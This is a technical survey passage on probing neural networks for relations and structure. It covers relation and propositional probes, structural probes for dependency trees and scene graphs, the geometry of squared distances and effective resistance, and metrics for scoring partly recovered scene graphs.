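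Most pairs are unrelated, so a probe that always answers "no relation" is right on 8 of the running example's 12 ordered pairs, or 67%. A probe with separate outputs for left-of, in and behind is right 32 times out of 36, or 89%, if it always answers "no". Averaging accuracy over the four labels (the three relations and "no relation") lowers the first probe's score to 25%.

Tang and colleagues warn of the same effect in their boxes task, even when they count only objects that the text mentions. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, always answering "not in this box" is right for 86% of them. The accuracy of nearly 0.9 for their local probes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the baseline were 0.5.

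Training on equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs keeps the probe from defaulting to "no relation", but it also makes the probe predict too many relations in whole scenes. Suppose the probe detects 90% of true relations and wrongly reports a relation for 10% of unrelated pairs. A scene with ten objects has 90 ordered pairs. If ten are related and 80 are not, the probe will on average find nine of the true relations and wrongly report eight others. The decision threshold should therefore be chosen using complete scenes.

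### Where the object vectors come from

The experimenter averages the tokens inside each object's true outline, so the probe can't fail because it missed an object. Adding the outline's coordinates to the averaged vector would let the probe work out left-of from the coordinates alone.

**Matched slots.** In a slot-based model, each object's vector is the slot assigned to it by the matching step described earlier. If one slot contains both the ball and the cup, the probe has no pair of vectors from which to decode their relation.

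**Query outputs.** The queries of a multi-layer decoder exchange information through self-attention, so the decoder may have already compared the ball with the cup and stored the result in the ball's vector. Running the relation probe on queries computed without self-attention removes this possibility.

For text, the vector for an object usually comes from the tokens of its name. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token of the name is safer to use, because the vectors at earlier tokens can't depend on the rest of the name. A relation stated after both names may only be available at later tokens.

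Some probes don't use object vectors. *SpaRRTa* (2026) reads spatial relations from a whole image by averaging the tokens or using learned queries, and trains a separate probe for each set of three objects. This fixes which objects each probe covers, but every new set requires a new probe.

The relation may also be missing from a summary vector. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether spatial relations could be decoded from the final summary token of CLIP's text encoder. On its decodability measure, a linear probe scored 0.066 and a small network 0.086, while a linear probe on a list of the caption's words scored 0.359. Since the network barely improved on the linear probe, the relation was probably missing from the token rather than stored in a nonlinear form.

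Errors in finding objects limit the score for relations. If a probe has an independent 90% chance of finding each object, it finds both members of only 81% of pairs. The loss also depends on which object is missed. In the running example, missing the red cube removes three of the four relations, while missing the red ball removes only one. To separate errors in finding objects from errors in relating them, one can run the same relation probe on true regions and on predicted objects. The score on true regions measures only how well the probe decodes relations, and the difference between the two scores shows how much is lost in finding the objects. Reporting accuracy on only the pairs whose members were both found also helps.

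### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru) from separate readings of single tokens. Each of their texts describes two people, with a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each, which makes six propositions. The probe reads the language model Tulu-2-13b in three steps:

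1. For each domain (names, countries, occupations, foods), compare every token's activation with one direction per value. The token gets the value with the largest dot product, or "none" if all are below a threshold. Each direction is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values.
2. Compute a binding similarity between each attribute found and each name found.
3. Join each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

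The binding similarity is a symmetric bilinear form on the binding subspace, a 50-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. Feng and colleagues assume that the activation at "Peru" is the sum of a part for the word and a part that marks whom it belongs to. To find the subspace, they shift the marks of both people to their midpoint, so that the model does no better than chance at telling who lives where. They then shift the activations at one person's name and country by x and y, shift the other person's by −x and −y, and measure the probability F(x, y) of the correct answer. The matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to x and y shows which pairs of directions restore the link between person and country. Its 50 strongest directions span the binding subspace.

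The researchers fitted the probe on simple template sentences, then tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. Overlap is the number of propositions in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets.

| Text | All six right, asking the model | All six right, probe | Overlap, asking the model | Overlap, probe | Overlap, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
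| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The random subspace shows how well the probe does without binding. If the probe finds all six attributes but assigns three to the wrong person, three of its propositions are correct. The predicted and true sets together contain nine distinct propositions, so the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. This value, rather than zero, is the baseline for the probe's overlap.

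The results for single domains help to separate errors in finding values from errors in binding them. On the stories, the probes found all the names in 99% of texts, foods in 85%, countries in 92% and occupations in 88%. If these errors are independent, all four sets are right in 68% of texts. The full probe was right in 55%, so binding succeeded in about four fifths of those texts. For the Spanish texts, the same calculation gives 35% for finding the values and about three quarters for binding. Most failures would then come from finding values. If the errors tend to occur in the same texts, binding causes more of the failures than this calculation suggests.

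The probe was also more accurate than the model's answers when something interfered with those answers. When the researchers instructed the model to "Always answer the opposite", the overlap for stories was 0.48 for its answers and 0.90 for the probe. A model that answers wrongly here is following the instruction, so this result shows that the facts remain readable but is weak evidence of a fault in the model. After the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, the overlap was 0.00 for its answers and 0.68 for the probe. In a test with stereotyped occupations, both methods were biased, but the probe was less so.

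With three people, the similarity didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The similarity is also symmetric, so it couldn't tell Loves(Alice, Bob) from Loves(Bob, Alice). The probe names each relation by the attribute's domain, so it labels any country LivesIn and would fail on a text that gives both a country of birth and a country of residence.

### Cells for entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which the domain doesn't reveal the relation. In one set, the domain is cities, and each of three people was born in one city, lives in another, loves a third and dislikes a fourth. They propose that the activation at a city's name contains two indices, one for the order in which the person was introduced and one for the order in which the relation was introduced. The city where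 the second person lives would be in cell (2, 2) of a grid with 12 cells.

They found the grid with partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the target. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, around layer 15. Projected onto the first two directions, the activations form a grid with people along one axis and relations along the other.

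Interventions suggest that the models use this grid. When Dai and colleagues moved a city's activation across the plane, the model's score for that city was highest inside its own cell. When they shifted the relation index in an example within the question, the model favoured the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

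The indices seem to reflect more than position in the text, even though the third person's cities come last. A map fitted to texts with some cities removed or reordered still predicted the indices in the original texts, and vice versa, with an R² of about 0.8. Across 13 layouts, including some in which people have different relations, R² stayed around 0.95. The relation index also doesn't depend only on order, because relations with similar meanings had similar positions on the grid.

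The evidence for a structure shared between topics is weaker. A map fitted to one topic often worked poorly on another until the researchers added a correction for each cell, equal to that cell's average difference between the topics. Better predictions are expected because this correction uses the correct cell labels and moves each cell's average to the right place by construction. Using one correction for all cells would be a stricter test.

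On the stereotyped-occupation test, the cell method identified the right person with an accuracy of 0.95 for stereotypical texts and 0.94 for counter-stereotypical ones, higher than the propositional probe in both cases. The two methods were applied to different language models, which may account for part of the improvement. The texts are also machine-written, and it is not known how the models assign the indices.

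If this account is right, a probe for text would not always have to combine two vectors. The vector for the token "Berlin" alone would contain the pair of indices, and looking them up in a separate list of people and relations, in the order they were introduced, would give the triplet.

### Arrows in diagrams

The diagrams of Yoshida and colleagues draw their relations as arrows, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what "near" or "behind" means. Each has five labelled nodes, and the questions concern node A or the arrow between A and B. These are the percentages that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly:

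| Fact | Chance | Synthetic diagrams | Flowcharts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Colour of the arrow | 12.5 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| Whether an arrow exists | 50.0 | 81.2 | 53.0 |
| Direction of the arrow | 50.0 | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| Whether a two-step path leads from A to B | 50.0 | 55.9 | 50.0 |

Linear probes were trained on single tokens. At first, some reached 100% accuracy by decoding the colour of whatever node the patch contained, whether or not that node was A. Adding pictures without the target, labelled "absent", removed this shortcut.

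In the vision encoder, probes for the colour and shape of node A improved with depth, but probes for arrows stayed near chance in the synthetic diagrams. In the language part of the model, accuracy for arrows rose sharply at the question tokens that named the nodes. The model therefore seems to collect information about an arrow once the question specifies its ends. But each vision encoder probe read only one image token, and a probe that combined the tokens on A and B might have found the arrow's direction earlier.

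For the image tokens, the researchers report the accuracy of the best patch at each layer and count anything above chance as a success. This favours the probe, because with 200 test pictures and two equally common answers, the best of 250 unrelated patches would score about 60% even if they were all guessing. The sharp rise in accuracy at the node names is better evidence, because it occurs where one would expect it. For two-step paths, accuracy at the question's tokens was only slightly above chance.

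For direction, the gap between the probe and the model's answer may partly come from the wording of the question. The answer options for the edge "between node A and node B" are "forward" and "backward", but the question doesn't state which node is the start. A probe learns this convention from its training labels, which the model doesn't get. The interventions can't show whether the wording is responsible, because the model's accuracy on direction is already near chance and overwriting tokens hardly lowers it. The model usually answers correctly about the arrow's colour, and there overwriting the tokens that probes could read lowered accuracy by about 30 points more than overwriting random ones, both at the input and in the middle of the language part.

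A course project on a smaller model of the same family found the opposite pattern. In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-VL-4B which of several shapes an arrow pointed to, and it was right 92.1% of the time. When they asked which shapes were connected, it was right only 51.2% of the time. Their probes did well at detecting whether arrows existed but were near chance on direction. The probes used attention maps averaged over all heads, which record where the model attended but not what information it took from there, so their failure doesn't show that the direction is missing from the activations. The model's 92.1% accuracy on direction makes it more likely that the wording of the question contributed to the near-chance answers in the other experiment, although the pictures also differed.

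## Reading tree and graph distances with structural probes

Relation probes test each pair of objects separately, while a structural probe tests whether the network's activations encode a whole graph. It fits one linear map to make the squared distance between any two mapped vectors equal the number of steps between their nodes in the graph. The method comes from research on grammar, where the nodes are words.

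### One map for all distances

Linguists often represent a sentence's grammar as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root has another word as its parent. In the tree for "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps away even though it is next to "was" in the sentence.

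Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, predict the number of steps between words i and j from their vectors hᵢ and hⱼ:

D(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts only the matrix B, which is the same for every sentence. For a sentence of n words, the loss is:

Loss = (1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − D(i, j)|

Here d(i, j) is the number of steps in the true tree, and the sum runs over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating the training.

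This is a strict test because the map has to get the distance right for every pair of words, including those at opposite ends of the tree. Hewitt and Manning expect a deep network used as a probe to recover more of the grammar, but they chose the linear map to test a specific claim about the geometry of the vectors.

Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To find this direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second map B so that the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² equals the depth of word i, which is its number of steps from the root. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other. Most scene graphs have no root, so the depth probe suits only scenes whose relations form a hierarchy, such as a ball in a cup on a tray.

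### Recovering and scoring the tree

Computing a minimum spanning tree turns the predicted distances into a tree. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all the nodes with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs of nodes from closest to farthest, adding an edge whenever the two are not yet connected.

Suppose the running example had only the relations behind(D,A), left-of(A,C) and in(B,C), which form the chain D–A–C–B. A probe makes these predictions:

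| Pair | True steps | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| D–A | 1 | 0.9 |
| C–B | 1 | 1.1 |
| D–C | 2 | 1.5 |
| A–C | 1 | 1.6 |
| A–B | 2 | 2.2 |
| D–B | 3 | 2.8 |

The procedure adds the edges D–A, C–B and D–C, which connect all four objects. This tree contains two of the three true edges, or 67%. Linguists call this share the undirected unlabelled attachment score.

Hewitt and Manning's other score is a rank correlation. For each node, it compares the ranking of the other nodes by true distance with their ranking by predicted distance. In the example, the correlation is 1 for D and B, 0.87 for A and 0 for C, and the average is 0.72. The rank correlation covers all pairs of nodes, unlike the edge score, which depends on close pairs.

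Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences with ELMo and with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words:

| Input to the probe | True edges recovered (%) | Rank correlation of distances | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same with one random, untrained layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
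| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Linking neighbouring words recovers almost half of the edges, and a probe on a random layer recovers another 11 points. ELMo's lead of 17 points over the random layer is therefore the better measure of what it learned. Giving B more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gains, even though the vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers.

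### Why squared distances fit trees

The probe worked better with squared distances than with plain ones, and Hewitt and Manning left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a proof that squared distances can represent any tree exactly:

1. Give every edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others.
2. Put the root at zero, and put every other node at its parent's position plus the vector of the edge between them.
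3. Take any two nodes. The edges that both share on the way to the root cancel when one position is subtracted from the other. What remains is one unit vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each edge on the path between the two nodes.
4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a sum of m perpendicular unit vectors is m, the number of edges on the path.

For the chain D–A–C–B with D as the root, the positions of D, A, C and B are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), respectively. D and B differ by 1 in all three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3.

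PAIR, a Google research group, explains in a companion article that ordinary straight-line distances can't match the distances in a tree that branches. Suppose X is linked to P, Q and R. P and Q are two steps apart and X is one step from each, so X must be halfway along the straight line from P to Q. By the same argument, X is halfway between P and R. Q and R would then have to be the same point, but they are two steps apart.

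Coenen and colleagues also proved that every power below 2 fails for some tree. With a power of 1.5, for example, a node can have at most four neighbours, because any two of them must be more than 90 degrees apart as seen from the node.

The exact construction needs n − 1 dimensions for n nodes, so a map with 64 rows can represent trees of up to 65 nodes. A network could also get roughly the right distances by placing each word at a random offset from its parent, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It is not known whether BERT does this. In BERT, the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas the ideal is always 1. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent more than the plain tree. Squared distances can also represent trees with edges of different lengths if each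 unit vector is scaled by the square root of its edge's length.

### Graphs that don't fit

Unlike trees, scene graphs often contain loops. The full running example has one, because A, B and C are all linked to each other. Squared distances can still match its graph distances. If A, B and C are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and D is one unit directly above A, then D's squared distance from B and from C is 1 + 1 = 2, as required.

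However, a spanning tree with four nodes has three edges and this graph has four, so even perfect distances give a score of at most 75%. Instead, linking every pair of nodes with a predicted distance below 1.5 recovers all four edges.

For other graphs, no arrangement of points gives the right distances. Suppose two shelves each touch the same three boxes, and nothing else touches. The path distance is 1 between a shelf and a box, 2 between the shelves and 2 between any two boxes. Give each shelf a weight of 3 and each box a weight of −2, so that the weights add up to zero. Then multiply each pair's distance by both of its weights and add up the results:

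- The pair of shelves contributes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.
- The three pairs of boxes contribute 3 × (−2) × (−2) × 2 = 24.
- The six pairs of a shelf and a box contribute 6 × 3 × (−2) × 1 = −36.

The total is 6. For squared distances between points, such a total can never be above zero. If the points are xᵢ and the weights wᵢ add up to zero, multiplying out the squares gives:

Σ wᵢwⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = −‖Σ wᵢxᵢ‖²

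The left-hand sum counts each pair once. The right-hand side is minus a square, so no points have the required distances. A structural probe must therefore make errors on this scene, however clearly the network represents it, and so must a nonlinear map to points.

The errors can be small, though. The product of any pair's weights is at most 9 in absolute value, so the probe's errors must add up to at least 6/9, or 2/3 of a step. The probe reaches this minimum if it places the boxes at the corners of a triangle with squared sides of 2, and the shelves directly above and below the triangle's centre, each 1/√3 away from it. Every squared distance is then right except the one between the shelves, which is 4/3 instead of 2. The linked pairs are still the closest, so a threshold of 1.2 recovers the whole graph.

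An experimenter can find this minimum loss for any scene by fitting free points directly to the true distances, without a network. If the minimum is high, the target distances are the cause.

### Effective resistance

Effective resistance is a distance that squared Euclidean distances can represent for any connected graph. Imagine every edge as a resistor of 1 ohm and measure the resistance between two nodes. Resistances in series add up, and parallel routes lower the total. In the shelf-and-box graph:

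| Pair | Path distance | Effective resistance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shelves | 2 | 2/3 | three parallel routes of 2 ohms |
| Two boxes | 2 | 1 | 1/2 ohm from one box to the shelves, 1/2 ohm to the other box |
| Shelf and box | 1 | 2/3 | the direct edge, in parallel with a detour of 2 ohms |

With the same weights as before, the total is 6 + 12 − 24 = −6, which is allowed.

To see why resistance always fits, let L be the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. The resistance is:

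R(i, j) = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ)

The vector eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, a substitute for the inverse that L lacks. L⁺ has no negative eigenvalues, so it has a square root S, and R(i, j) = ‖S(eᵢ − eⱼ)‖². The columns of S are therefore points whose squared distances equal the resistances R(i, j). A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so the resistance between them equals their path distance.

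However, resistance makes direct links harder to recognise. The two shelves don't touch, but the resistance between them is the same as between a shelf and a box that do. No threshold can separate these pairs, and a spanning tree may wrongly link the shelves. The full table of resistances does determine the graph, because one can calculate L from it, but this calculation can magnify small errors in the predictions. Path distance is the better target when it nearly fits and the aim is to recover the edges. Resistance suits an experiment on how closely objects are connected overall. Under either measure, unconnected objects are infinitely far apart, so the graph needs an extra node, such as the room, that links to every object.

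A probe for the physical layout of a map should use squared physical distance as its target, rather than the number of steps between places. Suppose a network stores the coordinates of four rooms along a corridor. A linear transformation can place the rooms at 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 from the first room, whereas the step counts are 1, 2 and 3. In this example, rank correlation can't distinguish a network that stores coordinates from one that stores the graph, because both put the rooms in the same order. A test could include a wall between two nearby rooms, so that the route between them is long but the physical distance stays short.

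### Nonlinear versions

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with a curved function of it that has the same number of trainable weights:

D(i, j) = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, this probe recovered more true edges than the linear one in all six languages tested. The share rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. But the rank correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721 in English, and it was higher than the linear probe's in only three of the six languages. The new distance can't exceed 2, however far apart two words are, so training focuses on close pairs. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes part of the grammar nonlinearly. The gain in edges supports this, but it could also come from a loss that no longer fits the probe to distant pairs.

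*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) uses a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance from a point, as the number of nodes in a tree can grow with distance from the root. It argues that Euclidean probes may underestimate BERT's knowledge of grammar because they can't model trees. But Coenen and colleagues proved that squared Euclidean distances can model any tree if there are enough dimensions. If a hyperbolic probe scores better, the reason must therefore be how BERT arranges its vectors or a shortage of dimensions.

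### Adding labels and directions

Distances leave out the label and direction of each link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) recovers both from the direction of the difference vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) also describes the idea that such differences encode the relation between two words.

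Their polar probe uses one map B for distances and labels. Its loss is the structural probe's loss plus 10 times an angular loss. For every two edges, the angular loss is the squared difference between the cosine of their angle and a target, which is 1 if the edges have the same label and 0 otherwise. After training, the method works as follows:

1. Average the difference vectors of each label in the training data.
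2. For a new edge, choose the label whose average vector has the largest cosine with it, ignoring the sign.
3. Use the sign to decide which word hangs from the other.

One measure of success is how often two edges with the same label are better aligned than two with different labels, where chance is 50%. It was 95% for the polar probe, 74% for the structural probe, 80% for the raw activations and 50% for a polar probe on a network with random weights. The raw activations probably reach 80% because words of the same type, such as verbs, have similar vectors, so part of the label can be predicted from the words alone.

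At layer 16, the polar probe correctly identified the link, label and direction for 70.2% of edges in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. It recovered about as many links as the structural probe, so predicting labels as well didn't make it worse at recovering the tree.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the same code might apply to objects and their features in vision, but they did not test this. In the running example, the cube is left of both the ball and the cup. If every left-of edge had the same vector, the ball and the cup would be at the same point, although they are one step apart. If the vectors differed only in length, the three objects would be on a straight line, and their squared distances couldn't all be 1. The tree proof avoids this conflict because every edge has its own direction. The conflict also arises in grammar when two adjectives describe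 one noun, but it is likely to be more common in scenes, where one object can be left of many others.

Symmetric relations are also a problem. If A is next to B, then B is next to A, and the two difference vectors point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. But the loss is lowest when the cosine is 1. The labelled relation probes in the previous section avoid both problems because they don't need to fit all the objects into one layout.

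### Scene trees from captions

In *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022) applied the structural probe to images. They studied ViLBERT and UNITER, two versions of BERT that process a picture together with its caption. Both models take the picture as a set of regions, each with features from an object detector.

The probe needs a tree for every picture, and Milewski and colleagues built it from the grammar of the caption:

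1. Use the Flickr30k photographs, where annotators have matched phrases in the captions to regions.
2. Parse the caption into a dependency tree, and make the whole picture the root of the scene tree.
3. For each phrase, find its highest word in the dependency tree.
4. Climb from that word until reaching a word that stands for another phrase, and hang the first phrase from it. If there is no such word on the way up, hang the phrase from the picture.

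The distance probe did much worse on the region vectors than on the detector's raw features, and its score fell from layer to layer. It also did much worse than on the features after the model had converted them to BERT's vector size, so the larger size of the raw features can't explain the difference. For UNITER, which mixes text and picture in every layer, the score in the first layers stayed close to the score on the converted features. The depth probe scored slightly higher on the region vectors than on either the raw or the converted features, but its scores varied irregularly between layers.

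Milewski and colleagues suggest that the models' training tasks need only basic features of the objects and give no reason to store a scene tree. This is plausible, but the target itself is questionable. These captions could all describe the cube, ball and cup of the running example:

| Caption | Ball to cup | Cup to cube | Ball to cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue ball in a green cup stands near a red cube | 1 | 3 | 2 |
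| A green cup with a blue ball stands near a red cube | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A blue ball lies in a green cup near a red cube ("near" describes the cup) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The distances change even though the scene stays the same, so a network that represented the scene perfectly but nothing about the wording would fail to predict them.

The baseline is high even though the detector never receives the caption. Its features can predict the tree only through regularities between pictures and captions. For example, "hat" is often directly below "man" in the tree, as in "a man in a hat". The detector's score shows how much of the tree one can guess from the objects. The lower scores in later layers suggest that a linear map has more difficulty extracting that information there, but they give little evidence about whether the models represent which object is in or behind another.

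The models did have access to the grammar, since structural probes on the caption's words recovered about as much of the dependency tree from both models as from ordinary BERT, and hiding the picture hardly changed the result. The models apparently kept the grammar in the word vectors without copying it to the regions. It would be better to take a scene's graph from a simulator, for instance by linking each object to those it supports or contains. One could then describe the same scene with several captions and check whether the predicted distances stay the same.

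### Nearness and the kind of relation

An overall score can hide a probe's reliance on shortcuts. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural and polar probes on 80,000 constructed sentences as well as on ordinary text. Separating a subject from its verb by three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy for the link between them by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, but the predictability of the words made little difference.

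In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". The error was more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, so the probe was not just linking neighbours. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data connect adjacent words, which may have biased the map towards linking nearby words. The language models may also represent distant links less accurately, or in a nonlinear form.

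The same bias could arise in scenes where related objects are usually close together. A test set should include distant related objects with an unrelated one between them, such as a cube and a cup joined by a string that passes behind a ball. If the probe links the cube to the ball, it is relying on nearness. Training the probe on such scenes too would help show whether the fault is in the map or the network's vectors.

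Accuracy also depends on the grammatical relation. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of true edges recovered for each of 42 relations. In BERT-base, links within fixed expressions were among the easiest to recover. Links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, because adverbial clauses are about as common in the data as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, which the probe recovered far more often.

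Three properties of a relation explained 74% of the variation in these scores:

- **Distance.** Relations between words that are farther apart on average had lower scores.
- **Spread of distances.** For the same average (on a logarithmic scale), a wider spread went with higher scores, apparently because such relations include more short links.
- **Variety of head words.** The head is the word from which the other hangs. Relations whose heads have very different meanings had lower scores.

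The pattern was similar in five language models, although Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe for each stage of each model. They take the effect of variety as a sign that the models represent grammatical relations less abstractly than linguists do. The study doesn't show whether the models use what the probe finds.

The relation "in" usually involves a container such as a cup or a box, whereas "left of" can relate almost any two objects. A probe may recover "in" more easily because its objects are less varied. Reporting each relation separately and varying the containers would help reveal this. The next section covers how to combine such results into one score for a scene graph.

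### The nonsense-word test

Structural probes may also rely on what the words mean. "Dog" and "barks" are likely to be linked in any sentence that contains both, whatever its grammar. To check this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes only on normal sentences and tested them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They made the test sentences by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary sentences with invented words that had the same grammatical endings, which left the true trees unchanged.

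The researchers tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe by rank correlation and compared it with two baselines that ignore the words. One links each word to the next, and the other outputs the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over the typical tree fell from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on nonsense sentences, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on nonsense sentences, slightly below the 0.584 from linking neighbours. A second probe, trained to predict the spanning tree instead of the distances, recovered an average of 15.4 percentage points fewer edges on nonsense sentences than on normal ones, although BERT still led the best-matched baseline by 20.4 points.

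Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that the drop may be due to the probe rather than a lack of grammar in the models, since the probe was trained on sentences in which meaning was a useful clue. Training it on nonsense sentences as well would be a fairer test, but they had too few invented words for this.

The result may not conflict with the 2025 finding that the predictability of words hardly matters, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and vector, whereas an invented word has neither. The effect of varied head words in the 2026 study also suggests that structural probes depend partly on the particular words.

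Knowledge of which objects usually go together plays the role in scenes that meaning plays in sentences. A probe trained on balls in cups and books on shelves may place a ball close to a cup, and a book close to a shelf, wherever they are. One way to test this is to put the book in the cup and the ball on the shelf, keeping every position and relation the same. Familiar objects in unusual roles are safer here than invented shapes, because the network may represent an unfamiliar object badly for reasons unrelated to its relations.

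If the score falls, the experimenter can train a second probe on scenes with randomly combined objects and test it on new combinations. If the score then recovers, the network's vectors contain the layout and the first probe had learned to rely on familiar pairs. If it stays low, either the network also relies on those pairs, or it stores the layout in a form that distances under a linear map can't express.

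## Scoring a partly recovered scene graph

Most probes recover only part of a scene graph. Suppose a probe finds all four objects of the running example and describes A, B and C correctly, but labels the red ball D green. It reports the three relations left-of(A,C), in(B,C) and behind(A,D). It has missed left-of(A,B) and reversed behind(D,A).

Precision is the share of predicted items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the probe found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

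F1 = 2 × matched / (predicted + true)

### From objects to triplets

The scoring has a fixed order, because each step uses the results of the one before:

1. Match predicted objects with true ones, for example by position with the Hungarian algorithm. Reject any pair that is farther apart than a set distance.
2. Score existence. A leftover prediction lowers precision, and a leftover true object lowers recall.
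3. Score the attributes and positions of the matched objects. Report the position error together with object recall, because a probe that finds only the easy objects will have a small average error.
4. Score the relations, using the matching to translate the predicted objects into true ones.
5. Score whole triplets, which count only if the relation and every attribute of both objects are right.

| Items | Predicted | True | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
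|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, existence only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attributes | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Objects with all attributes right | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Directed relations | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Edges, ignoring direction | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Whole triplets | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| All facts (attributes and directed relations) | 11 | 12 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

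Directed relations and whole triplets have the same score only because the probe got the relation involving D wrong. If it had reported behind(D,A), its F1 for directed relations would rise to 0.86, but its F1 for triplets would stay at 0.57 because the probe would still label D green. A score that ignores direction, such as the tree-edge score used for structural probes, counts the reversed relation as correct.

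*PoSh* (2025), a method for judging image descriptions through scene graphs, scores finding a relation separately from attaching it to the right objects. Among the matched relations, it reports how often the subject and the object are each correct. In the example, all three predicted relation labels also occur in the true graph, but "behind" has the wrong subject and object, so both accuracies are 2/3.

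### Scores for ranked predictions

The table depends on a threshold, since the probe has to decide which objects and relations to report. Average precision removes this dependence by using the probe's confidence in each prediction. For objects, it works as follows:

1. Sort the predicted objects from all test scenes by confidence.
2. Go down the list. A prediction is correct if its attributes match those of a true object within a set distance, and no earlier prediction has claimed that object.
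3. At every correct prediction, note the precision so far.
4. Add up these values and divide by the number of true objects.

Suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for the miscoloured D, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. The precision is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at B and 3/4 at C, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75)/4 = 0.60. If D had the lowest confidence, the average precision would be 0.75. Ignoring colour raises the average precision to 1.00, so a study has to state which attributes must match and what distance threshold it uses.

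The scene-graph literature mostly uses Recall@K, the share of an image's true triplets that appear among the K highest-scoring predictions, averaged over images. Suppose the probe ranks its predictions as left-of(A,C), behind(A,D), in(B,C), left-of(A,B), and reports only the first three because the fourth is below its threshold. If we count relations between matched objects, Recall@3 is 2/4 and Recall@4 is 3/4, so Recall@4 gives the probe credit for left-of(A,B), which it never reported.

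Mean Recall@K computes recall separately for each kind of relation and averages the results, so rare relations count as much as common ones. A probe that found both left-of relations and nothing else would have a recall of 2/4 but a mean recall of 1/3. This makes the score noisier, since a single "behind" relation in the test data can determine a third of it.

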